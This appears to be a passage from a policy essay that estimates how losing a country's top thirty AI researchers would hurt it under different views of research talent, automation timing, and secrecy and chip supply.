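On the scarce-judgment view, losing thirty people at once is much worse than losing one. The AI Futures Project's curve for research taste can be used to estimate roughly how much worse. If a country has 1,000 researchers at its leading laboratories and loses the best thirty, its best researcher goes from about 3.7 times as good as the median to about 2.2 times. Large experiments become about 40% less valuable if the best researcher chooses all of them, but only about 4% less valuable if all the researchers choose an equal share. A country whose laboratories let a few people allocate most of the compute would therefore have the strongest reason to keep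 those people and the most to gain from training their deputies.

If automation is only a few years away, timing matters most. A researcher who received a three-year O-1A visa in December 2026 could work in the United States until December 2029, well past OpenAI's target of March 2028 for an automated researcher. A three-year travel ban starting at the same time would cover the same period. Restrictions on students would do little damage on this view, because someone who starts a doctorate in 2027 will finish too late to matter. But it would be reckless to base policy on this view, because a country that turned students away would lose a generation of researchers if automation turned out to be ten years off.

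If prices are weak evidence of talent, the country should worry more about what the thirty people know than about what they can do. China's travel rules make most sense on this view, because they are partly meant to stop people from revealing secrets. But knowledge of particular experiments goes out of date within a year or so, and DeepMind's paid leave protects it without confining anyone. The country would then need to replace thirty people who had learned to train large models through practice on a great many chips. It could do so fairly quickly if it had enough chips for others to learn on, so a shortage of chips could make losing them much more serious.
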